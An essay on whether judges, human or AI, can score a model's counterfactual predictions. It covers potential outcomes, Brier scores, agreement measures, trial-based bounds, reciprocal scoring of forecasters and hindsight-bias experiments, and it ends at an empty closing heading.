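# How well people can judge a model's counterfactual predictions

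## What the judge is asked to do

A counterfactual prediction is a statement of what would happen, or would have happened, under a condition that did not hold. People make such predictions whenever they ask whether a different treatment, policy or decision would have turned out better, and computer models now make them as well. Take one patient. She received drug A and died. A model, which may be a statistical formula fitted to hospital records or a chatbot with access to the case notes, puts the probability that she would have survived on drug B at 0.8. Somebody now has to say how good that prediction is. That person is the judge. (Where an AI system does the scoring, it is an AI judge.)

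People usually grade a prediction by waiting to see what happens. They can grade a forecast of rain for Tuesday on Tuesday. But no one can observe how this patient would have responded to drug B, because she never took it. The judge must grade the model's prediction using her chart, some medical knowledge and perhaps the model's stated reasons.

### Three outcomes for one patient

The observed outcome is what the record available to the judge shows; here, the chart shows that she died. The actual outcome is what really happened to her, whether or not the chart shows it. The counterfactual outcome is what would have happened to her on drug B.

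Observed and actual outcomes are mostly the same, and statisticians often treat them as one thing, as Miguel Hernán and James Robins do in their textbook *Causal Inference* (2024). In medical records they differ more often than one might guess. *Patient characteristics and health system encounters of decedents not marked deceased* (Sanz Vidorreta, Dudley and colleagues, 2024) followed 11,698 seriously ill patients of a large Californian health system and checked those listed as alive in the electronic record against the state's death file. The record had missed 676 of 3,596 deaths, or 19%. Clinics went on booking appointments for these patients and authorised refills for 88 of their medications. Matches to the death file could also be wrong. One patient matched as dead had 317 later encounters with the health system and turned out to be alive. A judge who relies on a wrong record makes a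 mistake before any counterfactual question comes up, and some outcomes mislead people even when the record is complete. The drug case assumes that the chart is right.

Statisticians use potential outcomes notation to describe what would have happened if the patient had taken drug B. Let Y(a) be her outcome if she takes drug A and Y(b) her outcome if she takes drug B on the same occasion, with 1 for survival and 0 for death. She took drug A and died, so Y(a) = 0 is her actual outcome. The model predicts that Y(b) = 1 with probability 0.8.

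Nobody will ever see Y(b), because she took drug A instead. Even if she had lived and taken drug B a month later, she would have been a month further into her illness and already treated with drug A. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference". He also described cases where the problem seems to vanish. Someone who flicks a light switch appears to see both outcomes, light and dark, in the same room. But this assumes that nothing else about the room changed between the two flicks, and it would fail if the light had been going on and off by itself. A computer program is much more like the room than the patient, because researchers can restart it from the same state. This makes AI systems convenient subjects for this kind of study.

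Y(b) also needs a definite meaning. Hernán and Robins imagine that Zeus would survive a heart transplant from one surgeon but die after a transplant from another, so "his outcome if he has a transplant" has no single value. Likewise, the outcome under drug B can depend on the dose and the starting day. If the model predicted the outcome of starting drug B after drug A had failed, a judge who imagines starting drug B at admission is grading a different prediction.

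A randomised trial assigns many patients to drug A or drug B by chance, which makes the two groups alike on average. Survival in one group therefore estimates what survival in the other would have been on the other drug. The trial gives the average of Y(b) − Y(a) over the patients, but not the value for each patient. Hernán and Robins illustrate this with an invented family of twenty, in which ten would die with a transplant and ten would die without one. The average effect is zero, although the transplant would kill six who would otherwise live and save six who would otherwise die.

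Even if a model's predictions have matched the charts for thousands of earlier patients, it may still be wrong about drug B. In *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, Zezulka and Genin (2025) distinguish forecasts, which concern actual outcomes, from projections, which concern counterfactual ones. They give an example based on a study of pneumonia patients in Pittsburgh, in which a model found that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. This was accurate as a forecast, because doctors sent asthmatics straight to intensive care, where they did well, but dangerously wrong as a projection of what would happen to asthmatics whom doctors sent home. Checking the forecasts against the charts would not have exposed the mistake. Similarly, a model could predict very well who dies on the drug they actually receive and still be badly wrong about this patient on drug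 B if, say, her hospital had kept drug B for its healthier patients.

### The score the prediction deserves

A common measure for predictions of this kind is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that occurs and 0 for one that does not. Lower is better. For a set of predictions, the score is the average of these squares. (The scale here runs from 0 to 1, as in the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores*. The meteorologist who introduced the measure, Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, added up the squares for "rain" and "no rain", so his scores are twice as large.)

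If the patient would have survived on drug B, the prediction scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, close to a perfect 0. If she would have died anyway, it scores (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64, which is worse than the 0.25 that a prediction of 0.5 would have scored. The chart, the autopsy, the nurses' notes and everything else the judge could read about what happened on drug A are the same in both cases.

The judge therefore has to fill in the missing outcome from her own beliefs. If she thinks the patient had a probability q of surviving on drug B, she should expect the prediction to deserve a score of 0.04q + 0.64(1 − q), and she will give that score if she is consistent. Judge error is the difference between the score a judge gives and the score the prediction deserves given the true outcome. The errors for three judges with different beliefs are as follows.

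| Judge's belief that drug B would have saved her | Score the judge gives | Judge error if she would have survived | Judge error if she would have died |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | +0.06 | −0.54 |
| 0.5 | 0.34 | +0.30 | −0.30 |
| 0.2 | 0.52 | +0.48 | −0.12 |

A positive error means the judge was too harsh on the model, and a negative error means she was too lenient. All three judges have read the same chart and done the arithmetic correctly. Which of them did best depends on Y(b), which was not observed, so nobody can compute judge error for this patient. Researchers can measure it only in a setting where they can also run the condition that did not hold.

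Using the judge's belief in place of the outcome also means that the best score goes to whichever prediction matches that belief. Brier designed his score to give forecasters no reason to hedge or play the system. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 0.8 expects a score of 0.16 if he says 0.8 and 0.20 if he says 1, so exaggerating worsens his expected score. Statisticians call a score with this property proper. Kolassa, in *The Brier score and its decomposition*, notes that absolute differences lack it because they reward forecasters for going to extremes. But the Brier score has this property only when predictions are scored against the actual outcome. The judge in the middle row of the table gives 0.34 to the prediction of 0.8 and would have given a better score, 0.25, to a prediction of 0.5, whatever drug B would really have done.

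A single Brier score is weak evidence about a single prediction, even for someone who could see Y(b). Perhaps nothing settled in advance how the patient would respond to drug B, and she simply had a 0.8 chance of the outcome. Hernán and Robins allow for potential outcomes that are random in this way. The model's prediction would then have been exactly right, and whether it scored 0.04 or 0.64 would have been luck. The average score would settle near 0.16 only over many such patients. This is one of several limits that would remain even with perfect data.

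### Confidence and agreement

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of judgements that prove right. Kolassa gives an example with 64 predictions. Twelve events were given a probability of 0.75, and nine of them occurred, so the predictions at that level were perfectly calibrated. Eight events were given a probability of 1, but only seven occurred. Those predictions were mildly overconfident, meaning that the stated confidence was higher than the share that proved right.

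The same test applies to judges. A judge might review twenty deaths on drug A, say each time with 90% confidence whether drug B would have saved the patient, and be right in only twelve cases, or 60%. Overconfidence is especially harmful here because the judge's belief goes directly into the score. In the table, the judge at 0.9 has the smallest error if she is right and the largest if she is wrong.

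Well-calibrated predictions can still be uninformative, though. In Brier's example, it rained on three of ten occasions. A forecaster who gave a 0.3 chance of rain every time would have been perfectly calibrated and scored 0.42 on Brier's doubled scale, where lower is better. The actual forecasts, which varied between occasions, scored 0.19.

Calibration, like judge error, takes true outcomes to compute. Inter-rater reliability does not, and this goes a long way towards explaining its appeal to people who study expert judgement. It is how far different judges give the same score to the same case. For yes-or-no judgements the usual measure is kappa, which corrects the raw rate of agreement for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

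kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Suppose two doctors each review 100 deaths and judge whether drug B would have saved the patient. Both say yes in 40 cases, both say no in 40, and they disagree in the other 20, with each doctor saying yes in ten of those. They agree in 80% of cases. Each says yes half the time, so they would agree in 50% of cases by chance, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. If both instead say yes in 85 cases and no in 5, and split evenly on the remaining 10, raw agreement rises to 90%. But each doctor now says yes 90% of the time, so chance agreement is 82% and kappa falls to 0.44.

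For ratings on a scale, weighted kappa penalizes small disagreements less than large ones. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) reports a weighted kappa of 0.592 between human labels and an AI judge that rated how faithfully machine-written sentences rendered their source data. On a repeat run, 11.1% of the judge's scores changed and the kappa was 0.568.

When judges give numbers, researchers tend to use the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between cases. Suppose that one doctor puts three patients' chances on drug B at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and a second puts them at 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0. The doctors rank the patients identically, but the second is always 0.2 higher. The variance between patients is 0.09 and the variance between doctors 0.02, so the intraclass correlation is 0.09 / 0.11, or about 0.82. (Another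 version ignores constant gaps of this kind and would give 1. Which version a study reports can matter a good deal.)

None of these figures measures whether the judges are right. Suppose two doctors share a theory that drug B works in the young and fails in the old. They judge whether it would have prevented each of 100 deaths, half of them of young patients, and agree every time, for a kappa of 1. If drug B is in fact toxic to the young and would have saved the old, both doctors are wrong in all 100 cases. Disagreement does set a minimum on error, because when two doctors give opposite answers to the same yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong. The 20 split cases in the first example therefore guarantee at least 20 wrong answers among the 200.

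### Three roles

People do three tasks in the relevant studies. In the drug case, the judge scores a model's prediction. In other studies, people predict how a model will behave or make the counterfactual claim themselves. Only studies in which people score predictions give direct evidence of how well they score, and only if the researchers know the counterfactual outcome.

Such studies are scarce. A closely related one is *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026), in which a system generates reports of what would have happened in experiments on 5G mobile networks. A judge decides whether each report matches a true account of the counterfactual outcome in meaning. The true outcome is available, which is rare. But the judge is an AI and sees that outcome, so its task is closer to marking an exam with an answer key than to grading the prediction about drug B. The study would become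 the direct test if a person judged the reports without seeing the true outcomes.

In the second kind of study, people see how a model answered one question and try to predict its answer to an altered one. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes a typical procedure, though again an AI judge makes the predictions. The judge first sees only the original question, the model's answer and the follow-up question, and then gets the model's explanation as well. The experimenters can find the correct answer by asking the model the follow-up question. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) compares people with an AI judge on this task, using raw agreement, which is not corrected for chance. Such studies can show how well someone infers an unseen response from a seen one, and whether an explanation improves their predictions or only makes them more confident.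 They don't show whether people who couldn't make a good prediction themselves can still recognise a bad one.

The third kind doesn't have to involve a model. A doctor reads the chart and says whether the patient would have lived with different care. A judge scoring a model's prediction has to use the same kind of belief in place of the missing outcome, so anything that distorts the belief also distorts the score. Studies of such claims can show how much reviewers disagree and whether knowing about the death changes their answers, and the effect on scores can then be calculated. If one reviewer puts the patient's chance on drug B at 0.9 and another at 0.2, the first will give the model's prediction a score of 0.10 and the second 0.52, and the chart can't show which reviewer is closer to the truth.

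## What can be scored when the counterfactual outcome never occurs

A model can correctly predict the recovery rate in both arms of a trial and still be wrong, for every patient, about what would have happened in the other arm. Suppose doctors give a drug to a randomly chosen half of the patients in a trial and nothing to the rest, and in each arm half recover and half die. Two models of the drug fit this result. In the no-effect model, the drug changes nobody's outcome. In the reversal model, it saves everyone who would have died without it and kills everyone who would have recovered.

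| | No-effect model | Reversal model |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who recover either way | 50% | 0% |
| Patients who die either way | 50% | 0% |
| Patients who recover only with the drug | 0% | 50% |
| Patients who recover only without the drug | 0% | 50% |
| Recovery rate in the untreated arm | 50% | 50% |
| Recovery rate in the treated arm | 50% | 50% |

Both models fit the trial exactly, and would still do so if it had a million patients. Each gives every patient a 0.5 chance of recovery in either arm, so each has an average Brier score of 0.25. But they disagree about whether an untreated patient who recovered would also have recovered on the drug. The no-effect model predicts that she would, while the reversal model predicts that she would have died. One of these predictions should get a Brier score of 0 and the other a score of 1, but we can't tell which from the trial.

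Many other models fit equally well. *Causal Inference Through the Structural Causal Marginal Problem* (2022) gives a formula for the share of people whose outcome would flip if their treatment changed. In the terms of this trial it is

share who flip = death rate untreated + death rate treated − 2λ

where λ is the share of patients who would die either way. With both death rates at one half, the share is 1 − 2λ, and λ can lie anywhere from 0 to 0.5. The drug might therefore change the outcome of nobody, of everybody, or of any share in between. The trial supplies the two death rates but not λ, which depends on both outcomes of the same person.

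*The Digital Twin Counterfactual Framework* (Laudy, 2026) proposes building a computer replica of each patient, running it with and without treatment, and comparing the simulated outcome with the real one in the arm the patient was in. If the simulated survival rate is within 5 percentage points of the true one in both arms, for every kind of patient, then the simulated average effect is within 10 points of the truth. But no comparison with real patients can test how the two outcomes are related within one person, because only one of them is ever observed. The simulator pairs the outcomes by running both versions with the same random draw, which is an assumption made by whoever wrote the program.

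Without a trial, someone who has checked the simulator on treated patients must also assume that it does as well on untreated ones. Laudy adds an "extrapolation penalty" to the error for this step, and expects it to be small when comparing two doses of one drug and possibly large when comparing a drug with surgery. Accurate predictions after deployment don't justify the assumption either. If hospitals had sent asthmatics home because the pneumonia model rated them as low risk, the resulting deaths would have revealed the mistake. Zezulka and Genin describe an employment office where the mistake would stay hidden. Caseworkers withhold training from people whom a model rates as likely to stay unemployed, those people stay unemployed, and the forecasts look excellent. Yet in Swiss data, the training tended to help high-risk workers more.

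### What a trial can still rule out

The share of patients who would die on drug A but survive on drug B is at least the gain in survival from A to B. It can't exceed either the share who die on A or the share who survive on B. In the invented trial, recovery is 50% in both arms, so the share could be anywhere from 0 to 50%. Trials with other recovery rates give a narrower range. *Counterfactual Harm* (2025) derives bounds on benefit and harm from a trial's two recovery rates in this way.

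The patient in the running example died on drug A, and the model put her chance of survival on drug B at 0.8. Suppose a trial finds that 50% of such patients survive on A and 90% on B. Then between 40% and 50% of all patients would die on A but survive on B. Since 50% die on A, B would have saved between 80% and 100% of those who died. If the model gives 0.8 to every patient who died on A, its average Brier score must lie between 0.04 and 0.16, even though nobody has observed a counterfactual outcome. A judge who believes that B would have saved only 20% of these patients contradicts the trial. If the trial had instead found 50% survival on both drugs, the average score could be anything from 0.04 to 0.64, the same range as without a trial.

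Patient characteristics can narrow the range further, as *Nonparametric Identification and Inference for Counterfactual Distributions with Confounding* (2026) shows. In the earlier trial of a drug against nothing, half of the patients might be young and half old, with 90% of the young and 10% of the old recovering in both arms. These rates would rule out the reversal model, under which 90% of the young would die on the drug. Of the young patients who recovered untreated, at most one in nine would have died on the drug. For an old patient who recovered untreated, though, the probability of dying on the drug could still be anything from 0 to 1.

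*The Promises of Multiple Experiments* (2025) shows that several experiments, together with some assumptions, can also determine the share of patients of each type. Suppose that at another hospital 80% of patients recover without the drug. The no-effect model predicts that 80% would recover there with the drug, and the reversal model predicts 20%, so a second trial at that hospital could distinguish them. This works only if patients who would have died untreated have the same chance of recovering with the drug at both hospitals, and so do patients who would have recovered untreated. Even if the judge knew the exact shares, she could score the model only on average, because she still wouldn't know which type a given patient belongs to, as *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) points out.

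### Judging a new model by an old trial

A similar problem comes up whenever a hospital or court updates a model that people use to make decisions. A trial has tested the old version, but nobody will pay for a new trial after every update, so the effect the new version would have had is counterfactual. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues, 2026) shows how to bound this effect.

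Their running example is a program that suggests diagnoses to radiologists. Researchers can run the new program on the X-rays from the old trial, and later records give the true diagnosis. They don't know how the patients would have fared if the radiologists had seen the new suggestions. For a lower bound on the average outcome, they look for a floor for each patient:

- If the new program would have left the case to the radiologist, and so did some arm of the trial, the average outcome in that arm is the estimate.
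- If a program in the trial made the same suggestion, its patients' outcomes can serve as the floor. When the suggestion was right, this program must have been no more accurate than the new one on such patients, and when it was wrong, no less accurate. (The assumption is that radiologists follow an accurate program more often, which helps when it is right and hurts when it is wrong.)
- If the new program is right and no program in the trial gives a floor of that kind, the outcomes under a program that was wrong can serve as one. This rests on an assumption that the researchers call counterfactual correctness: a correct suggestion never leaves a patient worse off than an incorrect one would have.
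- Otherwise the floor is the worst possible outcome.

The upper bound is analogous. Trial data can refute the assumption of counterfactual correctness. The assumption is false if patients on whom two programs disagreed did better on average with the program that was wrong. Passing this test is only weak evidence for the assumption, because the assumption is about each patient and the test compares averages.

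Zhang and colleagues tried the method on a simulation built from a real experiment in which courts showed risk scores to bail judges. The outcome was a number between 0 and 1 that was higher when defendants appeared at trial and slightly lower when judges required bail. Because the researchers had written the rules for how the simulated judges and defendants behaved, they knew the true value for each new alert system.

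| Data available | New alert system | Bounds | Width | Width by an earlier method | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial with alerts above a score of 3 | Alerts above a score of 1 | 0.430 to 0.761 | 0.331 | 0.704 | 0.726 |
| Trial with alerts above a score of 3 | Alerts from a new risk score | 0.616 to 0.737 | 0.121 | 0.362 | 0.728 |
| No trial | Alerts above a score of 3 | 0.624 to 0.764 | 0.140 | 0.281 | 0.696 |
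| No trial | Alerts above a score of 1 | 0.349 to 0.803 | 0.454 | 0.802 | 0.695 |

The bounds contained the true value every time and were much narrower than those from Chen and Oberst's earlier method. They were widest where the new system raised alerts on many defendants who had none in the old data. In the first row, 28.1% of defendants triggered an alert in the trial and 80.2% would have under the new system. Given those bounds, a judge could reject a prediction that the new system would bring the average outcome to 0.9, but could not choose between predictions of 0.5 and 0.7.

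The researchers do not claim that their bounds are the narrowest possible, again because one of each patient's two outcomes is missing. Suppose the new program is right about a group of patients, two programs in the trial were wrong about them, and the average outcome under each of those two was 0.75. The floor for the new program's average outcome is then 0.75. Averaging the better of each patient's two outcomes might give a higher floor, but each patient went through the trial with only one program.

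The method also needs a correct answer for every person, and the prediction must not be able to affect that answer. A diagnosis usually qualifies. In the bail simulation, the correct answer was whether the defendant would fail to appear if released without bail, which no court learns about a defendant who had to post bail. When the researchers hid these cases, the bounds in the third row widened from 0.140 to 0.204 and still contained the true value. But for the patient who died on drug A, the correct answer is her outcome on drug B, which nobody observed, so the method can't be used.

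Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, discuss a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a bail judge saw risk scores only in even-numbered cases. A judge who sees scores in half of her cases may ignore them all to treat defendants consistently. If so, the trial measures how she behaves when she sees half the scores, and bounds based on it may not hold for a court that shows her every score.

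### Forecasts that depend on a condition

When the counterfactual can't be observed, asking forecasters in advance what will happen under each policy, and scoring the forecast for the policy that is adopted, doesn't reliably test their judgment of the policy's effect. The forecast also reflects the conditions that lead to the policy. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) give the example of a mask mandate in *Reciprocal Scoring*. Governments are more likely to impose a mandate when a pandemic is severe. Even a forecaster who is sure that masks save lives should therefore expect more deaths if there is a mandate than if there is none.

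A hypothetical example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose a pandemic is equally likely to be severe or mild. Without a mandate, it kills 500,000 people if severe and 100,000 if mild, and a mandate cuts deaths by a fifth in both cases. The government imposes a mandate with probability 0.9 if the pandemic is severe and 0.1 if it is mild. Expected deaths are 368,000 given a mandate and 140,000 given none. If the government instead imposed a mandate regardless of severity, expected deaths would be 240,000, compared with 300,000 if it never imposed one.

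Statisticians distinguish P(Y given X), the probability of Y among cases where X happens, from P(Y given do(X)), the probability of Y if someone makes X happen. The two are equal when nothing that affects Y also affects whether X happens, and randomising X ensures this. A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated on P(Y given X) and still be wrong about whether making X happen raises or lowers the probability of Y.

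Prediction markets have the same problem. In a conditional market, traders bet on how many people will die if there is a mandate, and the market refunds them if there isn't one. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* criticises futarchy, a proposal to let such markets choose policies. It gives the example of a bet that a random person will die. This bet should be cheaper if it is conditional on her having high vitamin D, even if vitamin D does nothing, because people with high vitamin D tend to be thinner and richer.

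Karger and colleagues instead ask how many people would die if the government imposed the mandate immediately, with all else equal, and subtract the answer from a baseline forecast without it. The forecaster then has no reason to consider why the government acted. But if the government doesn't impose the mandate, nobody will find out whether her answer was right.

### Paying for one branch only

Even a forecaster who understands the question may have a reason to lie. Suppose a doctor asks an expert how likely a patient is to recover with surgery and how likely with tablets, then chooses the treatment with the higher forecast. The doctor pays the expert according to his Brier score for that treatment, where lower is better. The expert believes the chances are 0.5 with surgery and 0.1 with tablets. If he reports this honestly, the doctor operates and his expected score is 0.25. If he claims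 that surgery never works, the doctor prescribes tablets and his expected score improves to 0.09, because failure on tablets is easy to predict. The false forecast for surgery doesn't affect his score, since the doctor never operates.

*General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) notes that an ordinary proper score can still reward lying when only one option will be tried. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) makes the same point about markets that always choose the option with the best forecast. The remedy in that work is to give every option some chance of being chosen. The doctor might follow the higher forecast nine times in ten and the lower one otherwise, then divide the expert's score by the probability of the treatment she gave. The expert then expects a score of 0.34 if he is honest and 0.59 if he lies about surgery, so he does better by being honest,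 since lower scores are better.

The drawback is that one patient in ten gets the treatment the expert thinks is worse. The doctor could reduce this to one in a thousand, but then the score on that rare patient would be weighted a thousandfold. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) describes how such small probabilities make payments highly variable and expose the organiser to large losses. It is also too late to randomise for a patient who has already died on drug A, and outside simulated worlds no one can observe her outcome under both treatments.

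### Rewarding forecasters for predicting each other

Reciprocal scoring drops the outcome altogether. The method of Karger and colleagues works as follows:

1. The organiser recruits forecasters with strong records on questions whose answers did come in, and divides them into two groups that do not communicate.
2. Both groups get the same question, such as how many people would die under an immediate mask mandate.
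3. Each forecaster tries to predict the median forecast of the other group.
4. The organiser pays each forecaster more the closer she comes to that median.

The idea is that a forecaster who expects the other group to work hard and aim for the truth does best by doing the same. But forecasters can also win by agreeing on a careless answer. Karger and colleagues imagine that Anna, Bob and Charlie must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and that they share a prize only if all three agree. They can say 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. All three answers are equilibria, meaning that once everyone has settled on one of them, nobody gains by changing alone, and the payment doesn't favour 500 million over 0.

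To remove the lazy equilibria, the researchers assume that Anna always makes the effort, and that Bob and Charlie know someone in the tournament does, though not necessarily who. They also assume that everyone expects careful research to lead them all to the same answer. Bob and Charlie can then win only by doing the research. The choice of forecasters is therefore central. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* warns that good forecasters who know weak ones are taking part will predict the answer the weak ones would give, and everyone will converge on it. Karger and colleagues rely on "superforecasters", people who finished in the top 2% over several forecasting tournaments.

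The method could also fail when only one forecaster has read an obscure article. That forecaster would do better to ignore it, since the other group won't know about it. The researchers suggest using large groups that share information. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all 50 miss it is about 0.5%. Friends on opposite teams could also agree on a number in advance, so the researchers would keep membership anonymous and use more than two teams.

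### A test on questions with answers

In two studies by Karger and colleagues, people made forecasts but nobody scored a model's prediction, so the evidence comes from a related task.

The first study used questions whose answers would soon be known. In June 2021, 1,479 people recruited online forecast ten quantities for the last day of the month, among them COVID-19 cases in New York, the price of oil and the temperature in Sydney. After exclusions, 1,284 remained, split at random into three conditions. The researchers told 423 people that the five with the best Brier scores would win $100. They told another 428 that the prizes would go to those whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. The remaining 433 knew that a lottery would decide the winners. Seventeen superforecasters answered the same questions.

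Participants gave a median forecast and four other percentiles for each question. The table shows each group's typical error, on a scale where lower is better and the average in the lottery group is 0.

| Condition | Error of the median forecast | Error over all five percentiles |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Reciprocal scoring | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Brier scoring | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

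On the primary measure, the median forecasts, reciprocal scoring did as well as Brier scoring (p = 0.40) and clearly better than the lottery (p = 0.001). Across all five percentiles, Brier scoring did better than reciprocal scoring (p = 0.03). I would give that difference little weight, because the five-percentile measure sums the squared distance of each percentile from the truth and so penalizes forecasters for expressing uncertainty.

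In the researchers' example, a forecaster gives 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 degrees as her five percentiles. The temperature turns out to be 75, and her error is 1,125. If she had given 78, 79, 80, 81 and 82, her error would have been 135, even though 75 would have fallen outside her range.

The study shows that people try about as hard, and do about as well, when they predict an expert panel's forecasts as when they predict the actual outcomes. But the panel was competing on Brier scores, so its forecasts were scored against outcomes. When two groups predict each other's answers to a counterfactual question, neither group is scored against an outcome.

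### Thirteen policies against COVID-19

The second study had two such groups, made up of 22 forecasters with excellent records. In August 2020, they spent two weeks forecasting American deaths from COVID-19. They gave a baseline forecast for 2020 and 2021, then a forecast for each of eleven policies and two bundles of policies, assuming the government adopted it immediately. Forecasters earned more the closer they came to the other group's median.

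The forecasters expected a bundle of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to prevent the most deaths in 2020, about 48,000 at the median. They put the stay-at-home order alone at 27,500, the mask mandate at 20,750 and a $20 billion prize for a vaccine at zero. The two teams' median forecasts ranked the policies in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for 2020 and 0.85 for 2021, where 1 would be an identical order. The 2021 figure covers only three policies and the two bundles. Agreement was lower for the 25th percentile forecasts, at 0.60, and the 75th, at 0.74.

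Only the baseline could be checked against what happened, and it was far too low. The median forecast for 2020 was about 280,000 deaths, and the country reported just under 379,000. For 2021 the median was about 110,000, but the count had reached almost 317,000 by the end of September, already above the forecasters' 95th percentile of 300,000. Karger and colleagues point out that other projections at the time were similar for 2020. A low baseline can easily distort estimates of how large the policies' effects are, though it may not change how the policies rank. If a mask mandate prevents a fixed share of deaths, forecasters who underestimate total deaths by a quarter will also underestimate the lives it saves by a quarter.

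### From agreement to accuracy

Karger and colleagues take the agreement between the teams as a sign that the method gives stable forecasts of relative effects. But stable forecasts can still be wrong. Astral Codex Ten suggests that the teams may have agreed because both looked for the best paper on COVID-19 policies, found that the same study stood out, and reported its results. Any mistake in that study would then appear in both medians.

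The mathematical model in *Reciprocal Scoring* rules out a shared error by assuming that each forecaster receives an independent signal centred on the true answer. The median of a large group is then very accurate. But if everyone has read the same flawed study, and every signal is too high by the same amount, b, the groups' medians converge on the truth plus b as the groups grow. Comparing forecasts cannot reveal this error, because all of them contain it.

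The problem gets worse if one forecaster notices the others' mistake, because she then has a reason to copy part of it. In the model, she puts weight α on the truth and weight π on matching the others, and π grows with the prize. If she expects the others to be too high by b, her best forecast is her own estimate plus πb/(α + π), so she copies more of their mistake when the prize is larger.

Karger and colleagues reply to the worry about bias by pointing out that superforecasters have been well calibrated on many kinds of question, so a participant has little reason to expect them to be biased. This is a fair answer for a forecaster deciding what to submit. It is a weaker answer to the concern that forecasters share a mistake nobody has noticed, because their records come from questions with observable answers, and the same forecasters had just missed the baseline badly.

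The study's survey also suggests that some participants were trying to match the other team's forecasts rather than the truth. Of the 19 who completed it, 12 said they had always reported their exact beliefs, and seven said their reports had sometimes differed from their beliefs, by an average of 15%. Seven of the 19 thought their own team's median was a good proxy for the other team's "even if it was objectively inaccurate", and four suspected the other team of bias.

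The researchers also compared the ranking with later studies of such policies, which supported some of it. The forecasters had ranked a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people second from the bottom, and a study of 114 areas in Europe found that limits on large gatherings did little. But they had ranked the stay-at-home order as the best single policy, and several later studies found only weak evidence that such orders worked. Karger and colleagues suggest that the order in their question was stricter than most real ones. That may be right, but the later studies also estimate counterfactual outcomes, and could share mistakes with the papers that the forecasters read.

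A judge could use reciprocal scoring on the prediction about drug B. Two panels of doctors would each predict the other's median estimate of the patient's chances, and the judge would score the model against the result. If both panels shared a mistaken theory, like the two doctors whose kappa was 1, they would get the top score for predicting each other and still give the judge the wrong answer. Real panels might not agree that closely, since medical reviewers tend to agree poorly about individual deaths.

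## Psychology experiments on judging with the outcome known

Anyone who reads the chart of the patient who died on drug A learns the outcome before judging what else might have happened. Psychology experiments show how knowing an outcome can distort a judge's beliefs, and therefore her scores, but their evidence on the scoring of models is indirect. In the experiments described here, people estimated how likely an event had been or rated another person's decision. Nobody scored a model's counterfactual prediction, and none of the forecasts or decisions came from an AI system.

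### Hindsight bias

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see a known outcome as having been more predictable than it was. The classic demonstration is *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003, reprinted from 1975). Students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a final sentence that presented one of four endings as true, a different one for each group, so three of these groups got a false ending. Everyone then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the passage.

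| Ending of the war | Average probability, students who saw no ending | Average probability, students who saw this ending |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurka victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

The percentages in the last column come from four different groups and add up to 171%, although only one ending can have happened. Students rated whichever ending they read as more likely than the uninformed group did. The same was true in all 24 comparisons across the events Fischhoff used, with an average rise of 10.8 percentage points. Reporting an ending roughly doubled the odds that students gave it.

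The ending also changed which facts seemed to matter to students. Those who read that the British had won gave more weight to the remark that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" (5.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.1 among those who read that the Gurkas had won).

Trying to ignore the outcome hardly helped. Fischhoff asked another 80 students to answer as if they did not know what had happened, and they still overestimated the probability of the reported ending by 9.2 points on average. Another group guessed the answers of students who had not seen an ending, and overestimated by 8.7 points. In a separate study, people predicted the results of President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. Months later, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to the events they believed had occurred.

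Attempts to replicate the version in which people try to ignore the outcome have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists a success by Chen and colleagues in 2021 with 890 people and an effect size d of 0.60, meaning that the two group averages differed by 0.60 standard deviations. If answers follow a bell curve, the average person who knew the outcome gave it a higher likelihood than about 73% of those who didn't. But Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, found no significant difference among 431 people in Brazil, and a d of 0.12 when they pooled all their comparisons. FORRT also lists a failure by Pinto in 2024, though its summary is so similar to the Seda study that it may describe the same data. Chen and colleagues also repeated a related experiment on how surprising research results seem, with 608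 people, and FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* gives a d of 0.40.

The bias also depends on what people are asked. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants rated an outcome 12.6 points less foreseeable and 8.5 points less inevitable after learning it than before. But, as in the Nixon study, they remembered their earlier expectations as closer to the outcome than they had been, by 7.2 points. A judge could therefore misremember her earlier opinion of a prediction even if the death surprised her.

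### When the outcome is evidence

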